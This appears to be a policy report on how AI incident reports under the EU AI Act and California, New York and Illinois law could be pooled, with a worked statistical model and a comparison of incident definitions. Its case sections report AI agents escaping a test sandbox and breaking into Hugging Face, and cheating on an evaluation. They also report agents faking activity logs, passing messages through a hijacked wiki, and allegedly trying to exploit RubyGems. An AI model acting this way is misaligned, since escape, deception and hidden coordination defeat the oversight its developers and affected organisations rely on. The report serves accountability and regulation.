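# Combining AI incident reports across jurisdictions and regulators

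## Who receives AI incident reports and what combining them could add

AI incident reporting means notifying a public authority or a public database when an AI system has caused harm or behaved in a way that could. Until recently, records of incidents involving general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, were voluntary. Journalists covered accidents and abuses, and researchers and volunteers catalogued the coverage. The European Union's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois now require the companies that train the most capable models to report certain serious events to a regulator. There are only a few such companies, which the American laws call frontier developers.

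Each reporting law specifies who receives its reports. A developer whose model contributes to a death may owe separate reports to the EU, California and New York, each with its own form and deadline, while news coverage of the death mentions none of them. Pooling, which means analysing such reports together, could help because serious events are rare, so any one regulator hears of few. A fault that affects several companies, such as one in a software tool they all use, may also appear only once in each regulator's reports.

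Companies must report a "serious incident" under the AI Act and a "critical safety incident" under the three state laws, and the legal tests behind the two terms differ. They send these reports, or filings, to regulators, whereas incident monitors are public databases built from news stories or volunteers' submissions. By early December 2026 no authority appeared to have published a dataset that combines filings from several regulators. California's annual summaries are due from 1 January 2027 and New York's from January 2028, so for now any calculation of the benefits of pooling has to use invented numbers.

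### The European Union's two routes

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains two reporting duties, which apply to different companies. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable models. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reprints the article, which requires these providers to report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". They must report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article doesn't set a deadline in days.

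This route has been open since 2 August 2025, when the rules on general-purpose models began to apply, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand information, require access to a model for evaluation and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover, according to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The AI Office still prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The same page says the Office has received information from providers since 2025, but gives no number of incident reports. Companies have had a reporting form since 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The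 Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to a much wider group, the providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment, education or access to essential services, and AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product. These providers report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the member state where the incident occurred. A provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hinder a later inquiry into causes. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every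 serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which redirects some of these reports. Providers of high-risk systems now report to the AI Office if the same company or corporate group also makes the general-purpose model underneath, or if the system forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the member state where the provider has its seat or legal representative. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists exceptions, including AI in regulated products and the systems of police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the change among the main ways the Omnibus centralises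 power.

Both routes therefore lead to the Commission, which is due to receive the frontier developers' filings and a notice of every incident that companies report to the 27 member states. In principle, this is the closest any of the regimes comes to a pooled official collection, but much of it will be missing for some time.

### Whether the EU's postponement also delays Article 73

The Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk regime, but it may not have postponed incident reporting under Article 73. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and Article 113 does not mention it. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital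 Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes 2 August 2026 as the day on which every remaining provision that the Omnibus left unchanged began to apply, which, taken literally, includes Article 73.

The literal reading has no practical effect, though, because Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is postponed except for its fifth paragraph. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk and nobody has to report under Article 73. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reaches the same conclusion and gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the dates when the reporting duty begins.

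Two passages in the Omnibus support the bank's reading. The preamble justifies the delay partly by the late establishment of national authorities, which would have to receive Article 73 reports. The Omnibus also moves AI-enabled machinery out of the Act's direct reach and instructs the Commission to write equivalents of several duties, including Article 73, into machinery law by 2 August 2028, so that no gap opens when the high-risk rules begin. The better reading is that the postponement delays Article 73 too, but this is not settled because the text only implies it.

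Even then the reports will start slowly. The Omnibus keeps a grace period for high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates. The Act applies to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully sold before those dates, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If Article 73 reports rise between 2028 and 2030, part of the increase may come from the growing number of systems subject to the reporting duty.

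### Three American states

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the copy of the law on the legal database Counsel Stack, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer may amend it later. Members of the public may report through the same mechanism, but the Office does not have to review their reports. The published annual summary covers only incidents the Office has reviewed, so it will omit any public reports left unreviewed.

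New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a developer must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models.

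Illinois follows on the same day with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security as the administering body. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a reporting limit of 72 hours from reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and lists the Attorney General as a second recipient. The public may report here too, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a form that closely follows California's.

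California, New York and Illinois all shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In California and New York, that urgent notice goes to a police or public-safety body instead of the usual office. Wiley Rein states that a New York developer must still send the usual office a separate report within 72 hours. California's text makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the urgent one, and it is unclear whether the ordinary report must follow. Reports of the most dangerous incidents could conceivably reach a police force and never enter the emergency office's data. Accounts differ on who receives the 24-hour report in Illinois. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* says it goes to the same two offices as any other report, while Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments,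 says it goes to law enforcement or a public-safety authority.

| Law | Who must file | Recipient | Ordinary limit | Urgent limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay" | None in the article | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority; AI Office for some providers | 15 days | 10 days after a death; 2 days for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
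| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 72 hours | 24 hours | 1 January 2027 |

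A clause in the state laws could reduce the number of reports the states receive. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares its intention to follow the federal standard then complies with California's law by following it, and the standard need not require any report to California. New York's office has a similar power. If either state used it, developers could file with the federal government instead, and the state's count would drop with no change in the number of incidents.

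### Voluntary and news-based records

Incident monitors operate outside these laws, and researchers cite two of them most. The AI Incident Database, open since 2020, relies on volunteers' submissions. The AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, dates from 2023 and draws on news stories. Nobody is required to report to either, and neither sets a reporting deadline.

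In draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) names AIM and the OECD's Common Reporting Framework, a shared list of the facts an incident report should contain, and commits to aligning with the OECD "wherever possible". *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) repeats this aim. Alignment would make it easier to match an official report with a news record of the same event. But the draft predates the Omnibus and covers only high-risk systems. Frontier developers report under Article 55, using a separate form.

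Some voluntary reports also arrive through official channels. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below the frontier threshold. Employees of frontier developers can report under a separate chapter of the state's Labor Code, and the Attorney General may pass their reports on.

### Why small counts mislead

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of failure occurs three times a year on average across the industry, and that any given regulator learns of each event with probability 0.3. If the events happen independently at a steady rate, their yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* events is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where *m* is the average. If the regulator hears of events at random, the number it hears of each year also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The regulator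 then hears of no events in about 41% of years, one in about 37%, and two or more in about 23%.

A regulator in this position can easily draw the wrong conclusion from yearly counts. If the true rate stays at three incidents a year, the regulator's count still rises from one year to the next about 34% of the time by chance. If the true rate doubles to six, the count fails to rise about 41% of the time. The count is therefore weak evidence for telling the public that incidents have or have not increased. It also doesn't measure exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. Two incidents in a year when use tripled may well mean that the product became safer.

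An official who receives only one report also cannot tell whether it describes an accident peculiar to one company or the first sign of a wider problem. A second report of the same kind makes it possible to compare the two cases and ask whether they share a cause. Two reports in a year are far fewer than a statistician would want before declaring a signal (a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation), yet in the example a lone regulator receives at least two in fewer than one year in four.

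### More events, if the regulators hear different things

If three regulators pool their reports, and each independently has the same 0.3 probability of learning of a given event, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The pool therefore includes the event with probability 0.657, and its yearly average rises to 1.97 events. The chance of two or more events in the pool within a year is 1 − e^(−1.97) × (1 + 1.97), or about 59%, so pooling more than doubles the chance of seeing a repeated failure.

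If instead developers file every report with all three regulators, combining the reports adds no new incidents, so the average stays at 0.9 and the chance at 23%.

Duplicates can also make pooling appear to help when it adds nothing. A duplicate is a second record of an event already in the pooled data. If three regulators with identical filings added up their totals without checking, they would record three reports for each event, so a single event would carry them past the bar of two. The chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−0.9), or about 59%. This is almost exactly the figure for independent regulators, but here it comes entirely from counting duplicates.

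Actual filings will fall between the two extremes, and where they fall depends on why regulators miss events. A developer has to notice an event and judge that it qualifies before it can report it. If it doesn't, every regulator misses the event. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer recognises 40% of events as reportable and then files with each regulator with probability 0.75, perhaps because the laws differ in what they cover. Each regulator still hears of 30% of events, but the pooled reports cover only 39%, and the chance that they include two or more events in a year is about 33%. Even with a hundred regulators, that chance would be only about 34%, because none of them can hear of events the developer did not recognise.

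Current laws look closer to the overlapping case. Wiley Rein reports that New York adopted California's thresholds for frontier developers (those with a model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations) and for large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine finds Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to those of the other two states. The companies covered by Article 55 are likely to be largely the same ones. Some filings will still reach only one regulator, because the reporting deadline runs from reasonable belief in New York and Illinois but from discovery in California, and because an event can meet the European test without meeting the American one. Even so, merging only the compulsory filings of all four jurisdictions might add few events that the best-informed regulator did not already have on file.

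### More detail on the same event

Overlap between reports is less of a problem for understanding an event than for counting events, because the regimes require different information at different times. If a developer had to report an incident in every jurisdiction, New York and Illinois would receive an account within three days of the developer reasonably believing that an incident had occurred, probably written before anyone at the company knew the cause. California's report could arrive as late as the fifteenth day and would state whether the model was in internal use. The AI Office's report should include the corrective measures the developer is considering. Comparing the reports would show how the company's explanation changed as it learned more, and an investigator could start by asking about any inconsistencies.

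The reporting forms limit how much combining reports can add. A short and plain statement filed in one state is unlikely to add much technical detail to one filed in another, and both California and New York let the developer decide whether to amend a report when new facts emerge. New York's office can require further information after an incident through its own regulations, which could make its file the most detailed of the three. In the EU, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate. When a system runs on another company's model, one failure could therefore produce two useful files, one from the system provider on what went wrong in use and one from the model developer on why the model behaved as it did.

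### New kinds of reporter

The third possible gain is information from people who see what developers miss or leave out. Users and victims can report directly in California and Illinois, and the AI Office may act on complaints. Employees can report in California. In Illinois, developers will have to commission independent audits, annually from 1 January 2028 according to Carahsoft, and give a redacted version to the agency and the Attorney General. An auditor examining how a company decides what to report may find events the company never reported.

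Government testers are another source. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model and evaluate it, so its staff may find a dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone. State laws will often not cover such a near miss, an event that could have caused reportable harm but did not, because for several kinds of incident they require an actual death or injury. A near miss they don't cover would not appear in any compulsory filing.

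These sources can help even when they miss most events. In the earlier example, the three regulators with identical filings have a 23% chance of hearing of two or more events between them. If they add a source that learns of only one event in five, but does so independently of the developers, the pool covers 44% of events and the chance of hearing of two or more rises to about 38%. The new source raises the chance by 15 percentage points despite being weaker than any of the regulators, whereas the second and third regulators added nothing. This result depends on the source being independent of the developers, which will not be perfectly true. Journalists often learn of an incident because the developer announced it, and a user may complain because of what the journalist wrote. Reports from the public are also harder to verify than a company's.

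Among the compulsory routes, Article 73 is the most promising on this measure because it brings in companies that build on frontier models but are independent of the models' developers. A recruitment firm or an exam board's supplier may encounter failures in daily use that the developer never sees, and it has its own legal reason to report them. Compulsory reports under Article 73 will start in December 2027 at the earliest, and the grace period will exempt many systems already in service.

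## What counts as a reportable incident under each law

Each law lists conditions for a reportable incident, and an event that meets any one of them qualifies. The lists differ enough that the same event can be reportable under EU law but not under California law.

### The AI Act's "serious incident"

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four outcomes, which the European Commission repeats in its draft guidance on Article 73:

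- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An event can be reportable without injuring anyone. For instance, a recruitment tool that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity may qualify under the fundamental-rights criterion. The infrastructure criterion is stricter because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible, so a power cut that engineers repair within hours may not qualify.

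All four limbs of the definition require that harm has occurred, which excludes near misses. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* compares the definition with Recital 110, which describes the systemic risks of general-purpose models as including "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Providers of these models therefore must assess harms they can foresee but report only harms that have happened.

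According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the Commission considers an indirect link between the system and the harm sufficient, so a wrong medical analysis counts even if it harms the patient only through a later clinical decision. This reading may not extend to frontier developers because, according to Freshfields' *Commission launches consultation on serious AI incident reporting rules* (2025), the draft leaves out Article 55.

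The draft also handles some harms poorly. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that it assumes each incident involves one system and one occurrence. Their example is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination. No single system malfunctioned, so it is hard to say which provider should file a report.

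### The wider list in the EU's code of practice

Frontier developers can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out ways to meet their duties under the Act. Its reporting commitment also covers cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not name. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the code's time limits are five days for these breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

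A signatory would therefore report a serious break-in even if it injured nobody and destroyed nothing. A company that has not signed can argue from the Act's own wording that a break-in without lasting damage is not a serious incident.

### "Critical safety incident" in the three American states

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, if death or bodily injury results
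- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not happen in a test meant to provoke such deception

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law counts only harm that arises from a model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

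Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that New York and Illinois define the term identically. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader. It covered "safety incidents", which included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or the escape of its weights, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version replaced this with California's definition, so only the deception part of the definition can now cover an event that harmed nobody.

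### The OECD's "incident" and "hazard"

The OECD's definitions create no legal duties, but they determine what its incident monitor lists. They define an AI incident as an event in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from developing or using AI systems or from a malfunction in one. The harm can be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

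The list of harms closely resembles the AI Act's, but the harm need not be serious or the disruption irreversible. Because the definition includes development, it also covers a model that has never been released.

| Definition | Near misses | Internal use | Testing before release | Harm without injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, serious incident | No | Disputed for unreleased models | Disputed | Yes |
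| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach counts even if no further harm follows | Disputed for unreleased models | Disputed | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois, critical safety incident | Only under the deception limb | Yes | Yes, except deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it | Only above $1 billion in damage, or under the deception limb |
| OECD, incident | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
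| OECD, hazard | Yes | Yes | Yes | No harm needed |

### The breach of Hugging Face

The disputed entries in the table became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Researchers had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Its one weak point was a service that fetched software packages from public repositories. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access.

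The models then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports that they broke in, took control of a server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local's summary of an investigation by the research organisation METR. No customer data was stolen, according to the event's entry in the OECD's monitor.

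Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI said it learned of the breach only from Hugging Face's disclosure, though Mission Local reports that the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

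The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes the malfunction as having "directly led to a cyberattack" and treats the compromise of Hugging Face's infrastructure as a disruption. The event was easy to classify as more than a hazard because harm had occurred and the disruption did not have to be irreversible. The monitor's entries do not represent the OECD's official views.

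### California's answer

At a 10 August hearing of the state Assembly's privacy committee, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception criterion could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine each of its elements. The models did use stolen information to cheat on their developer's test, but it is debatable whether they were being deceptive or just using every available means to solve the task. OpenAI's account supports the second reading. According to the news broadcaster DW, the company said the models looked for internet access "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

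SB 53 also has an exception for evaluations, but it covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running is therefore too broad. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI was measuring hacking skill and, as far as they know, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

They consider the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy, because a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. It is also defensible to argue that the event meets this element, because SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could arise, and this event involved both, although on a small scale.

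Some evidence came out after California had decided. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report, published in late August, two weeks after Snow spoke, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case for deception but does not establish the increase in catastrophic risk.

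New York and Illinois had no reporting law in force at the time. A similar breach there next year would raise the same doubts, because the laws use the same wording. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

### Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU

OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether the law required it to. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this rule applies when a model escapes its test environment.

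Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting regime. The Next Web adds that Article 55's duties begin once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was never released. The European Digital SME Alliance, in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, points out that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe and so came under the reporting duty.

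On a third reading, the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the European market, for example through a cyberattack, as Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told La Gazette France (*L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*). Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, say that the law does not cover testing and want the gap closed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

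Even if the Act applied, the breach would have to meet one of the criteria in Article 3(49). Hugging Face is hard to describe as critical infrastructure, the disruption was not irreversible, and nobody has shown serious harm to property. The code's provision on cybersecurity breaches is the closest match, and The Next Web describes OpenAI as a full signatory. OpenAI may therefore have been keeping a voluntary commitment when it notified the AI Office. A company that had not signed could have made a reasonable legal argument for not reporting the breach.

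Data-protection law is less ambiguous. HSF Kramer explains that a personal data breach is reportable in the UK and the EU whether or not a human carried out the attack. A data-protection authority could therefore have a record of a similar event when no AI regulator does.

### Requests for information and a possible investigation

The AI Office has since requested more information than the notification contained. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said on 14 October that the Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. According to Euronews, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office had found them insufficient. Anthropic was included because its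 model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. La Gazette France counts more than 30 requests to companies, on subjects from copyright to cybersecurity.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources also said the Commission could get around the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If it did, it could fine a developer without deciding whether the breach was a serious incident, and companies would be no clearer about what they have to report.

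### The RubyGems dispute

RubyGems is a public registry of shared software written in Ruby. In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, in part by trying to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claims about exploitation.

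Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. The headline presents this as a breach of EU rules, but the article acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an event must be to require a report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since it did report the Hugging Face breach, which appears to be its most serious known incident.

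If OpenAI's account is right, nothing reportable happened under any of the laws. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack that caused no known damage. Such a near miss would probably qualify as an OECD hazard but wouldn't meet any part of the definition in Article 3(49). The code's provision on breaches might not cover it either, because an attempt to exploit a flaw isn't clearly a breach. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the report is missing because of a dispute about the facts, a narrow definition or a failure to comply.

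Outsiders also can't always tell whether a filing exists. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report this to the EU. The Next Web, relying on Reuters, says Regnier confirmed a report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Anyone compiling a list of EU filings from press coverage would have to choose between the two accounts or mark the entry as uncertain.

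### Why an empty file does not mean nothing happened

The Hugging Face breach was a single event involving OpenAI, a California company, but it produced a filing in the EU, none in California and an entry in the OECD's monitor. The records differ because the definitions of an incident differ and because OpenAI chose to notify the AI Office. Comparing the number of records would therefore wrongly suggest that Europe had a problem California did not.

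The same effect can hide a trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one year AI agents break into outside companies four times without injuring anyone, cause one serious injury after escaping their developer's control, and escape another ten times without harm. If no event meets the deception limb, California receives one report. A regulator that applied the EU code to all of them would receive five, and a monitor that used both OECD categories and learned of every event would list fifteen. If break-ins double the next year and nothing else changes, the count under the EU code rises to nine and the monitor's to nineteen, while California still receives one report.

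Only a small group of events would meet all the definitions. An event would qualify if a frontier model on the European market caused a death or serious injury, either because its developer lost control of it or because someone had stolen or tampered with its weights. For example, a patient might die after an agent escapes its developer's control and disables hospital equipment. Mass-casualty events and damage above $1 billion would also qualify if they arose in one of the ways the American laws list.

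Most ordinary deaths involving AI do not meet all the definitions. If a patient dies after a doctor relies on a chatbot's wrong answer, the event may meet the health criterion in the AI Act and the OECD's definition of an incident. It is unlikely to be a critical safety incident in California, because the developer has not lost control of anything and far fewer than 50 people have died. Theft of a model's weights meets all the definitions only if someone is hurt. Events that meet them all are so rare that a pool limited to them would probably be empty in most years.

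### Proposals to cover near misses

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations, two of which would change what is reportable. One would add near misses, and the other would include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together they would remove most of the doubt about whether the Hugging Face incident is reportable. They would also make the RubyGems incident reportable if the researchers' account is correct.

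Kara also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, more reliable ways to attribute actions to particular agents, and rules on which data developers must preserve. He proposes trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and requiring developers to fix failures and share the lessons across the industry.

Arnold and Llerena argue that the present test is circular. A developer has to know whether a model was being deceptive, or whether catastrophic risk has risen, before it knows whether it must report, but investigators often need the report to find that out. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and security failures could all qualify, and loss of control or model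 theft would be reportable even if nobody was harmed.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of "incident" that includes near misses as well as events that caused harm, and notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, which can exist before any harm occurs. It is unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice.

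### The case for narrow thresholds

The main practical objection to counting near misses is the volume of reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". If every such attempt were a near miss, a single round of testing could produce hundreds of filings, and officials could easily overlook an important one. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes the goal as timely notification of "actionable information", a standard that hundreds of minor reports would rarely meet.

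Broader duties could also change how companies behave. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter warns that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reporting and leave government less informed. Arnold and Llerena argue that a company whose duty to report arises only from a risk assessment has a reason to do fewer or less rigorous assessments. They propose minimum requirements for the assessments so that companies cannot skip them.

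The effort of writing each report is a weaker objection, at least in the states, where a short, plain statement is enough. The volume of reports is a real difficulty, but it is more a reason to separate near misses from emergencies than to leave near misses out. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for many events that need no rapid response, a simple notice where a full report would interfere with fixing the problem, and the option of anonymised, aggregated reports. A quarterly table of near misses by type would take officials far less time than hundreds of separate filings, and would still show whether escapes from test environments were becoming more common.

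Pooled reports are also harder to compare if regulators change their thresholds at different times. If the EU began to require reports of near misses while California kept its present definition, the EU's count would jump in the first year and the gap between the two counts would widen, even if the models behaved as before.

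## When the law lets one regulator pass reports to another

To combine reports, officials must share them or information drawn from them, and each law restricts who may share and with whom. Suppose a frontier developer loses control of an agent, which tampers with machinery in a German factory and seriously injures a worker. The model is on sale in Europe, so the developer files a report with the AI Office, and from January 2027 it would also file with California and New York. Both state laws specify what a report must contain, but neither requires the developer to mention its other filings, so an official who has one of the three reports may not know to ask for the others.

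### What California can send

Under SB 53, both the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may send incident reports and reports from employees to "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies", according to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't specify how large a risk must be to stop a transfer, so an official may still send a report after weighing the risks. In the factory case, the official might first remove the details of the flaw that the agent exploited, since an attacker could reuse them.

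The list omits foreign governments and international organisations. A list of permitted recipients normally excludes everyone else, so California probably cannot send its factory report to the AI Office, although the section does not expressly ban this. It is less clear whether the list covers New York's agencies. "Appropriate state agencies" more naturally means California's agencies, because the phrase follows California's own Legislature and Governor, but it could include the agencies of any state.

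That reading fits the legislators' aim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a working group that the governor convened, argued for sharing reports with agencies with relevant expertise. According to *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill seeks to implement the group's recommendations. The transfer clause works well for passing a report about a pathogen to health officials, but it is much less useful for statistical comparisons of California's reports with Europe's.

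The Office must also restrict reports about a developer's internal use of its models to staff with "a specific need to know". If the factory agent escaped during internal use, this rule could make it harder to give the report to analysts in another department. The transfer clause also leaves out the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers submit. According to the committee's analysis, removing these summaries from public disclosure was one of the changes legislators made to address opposition to the bill.

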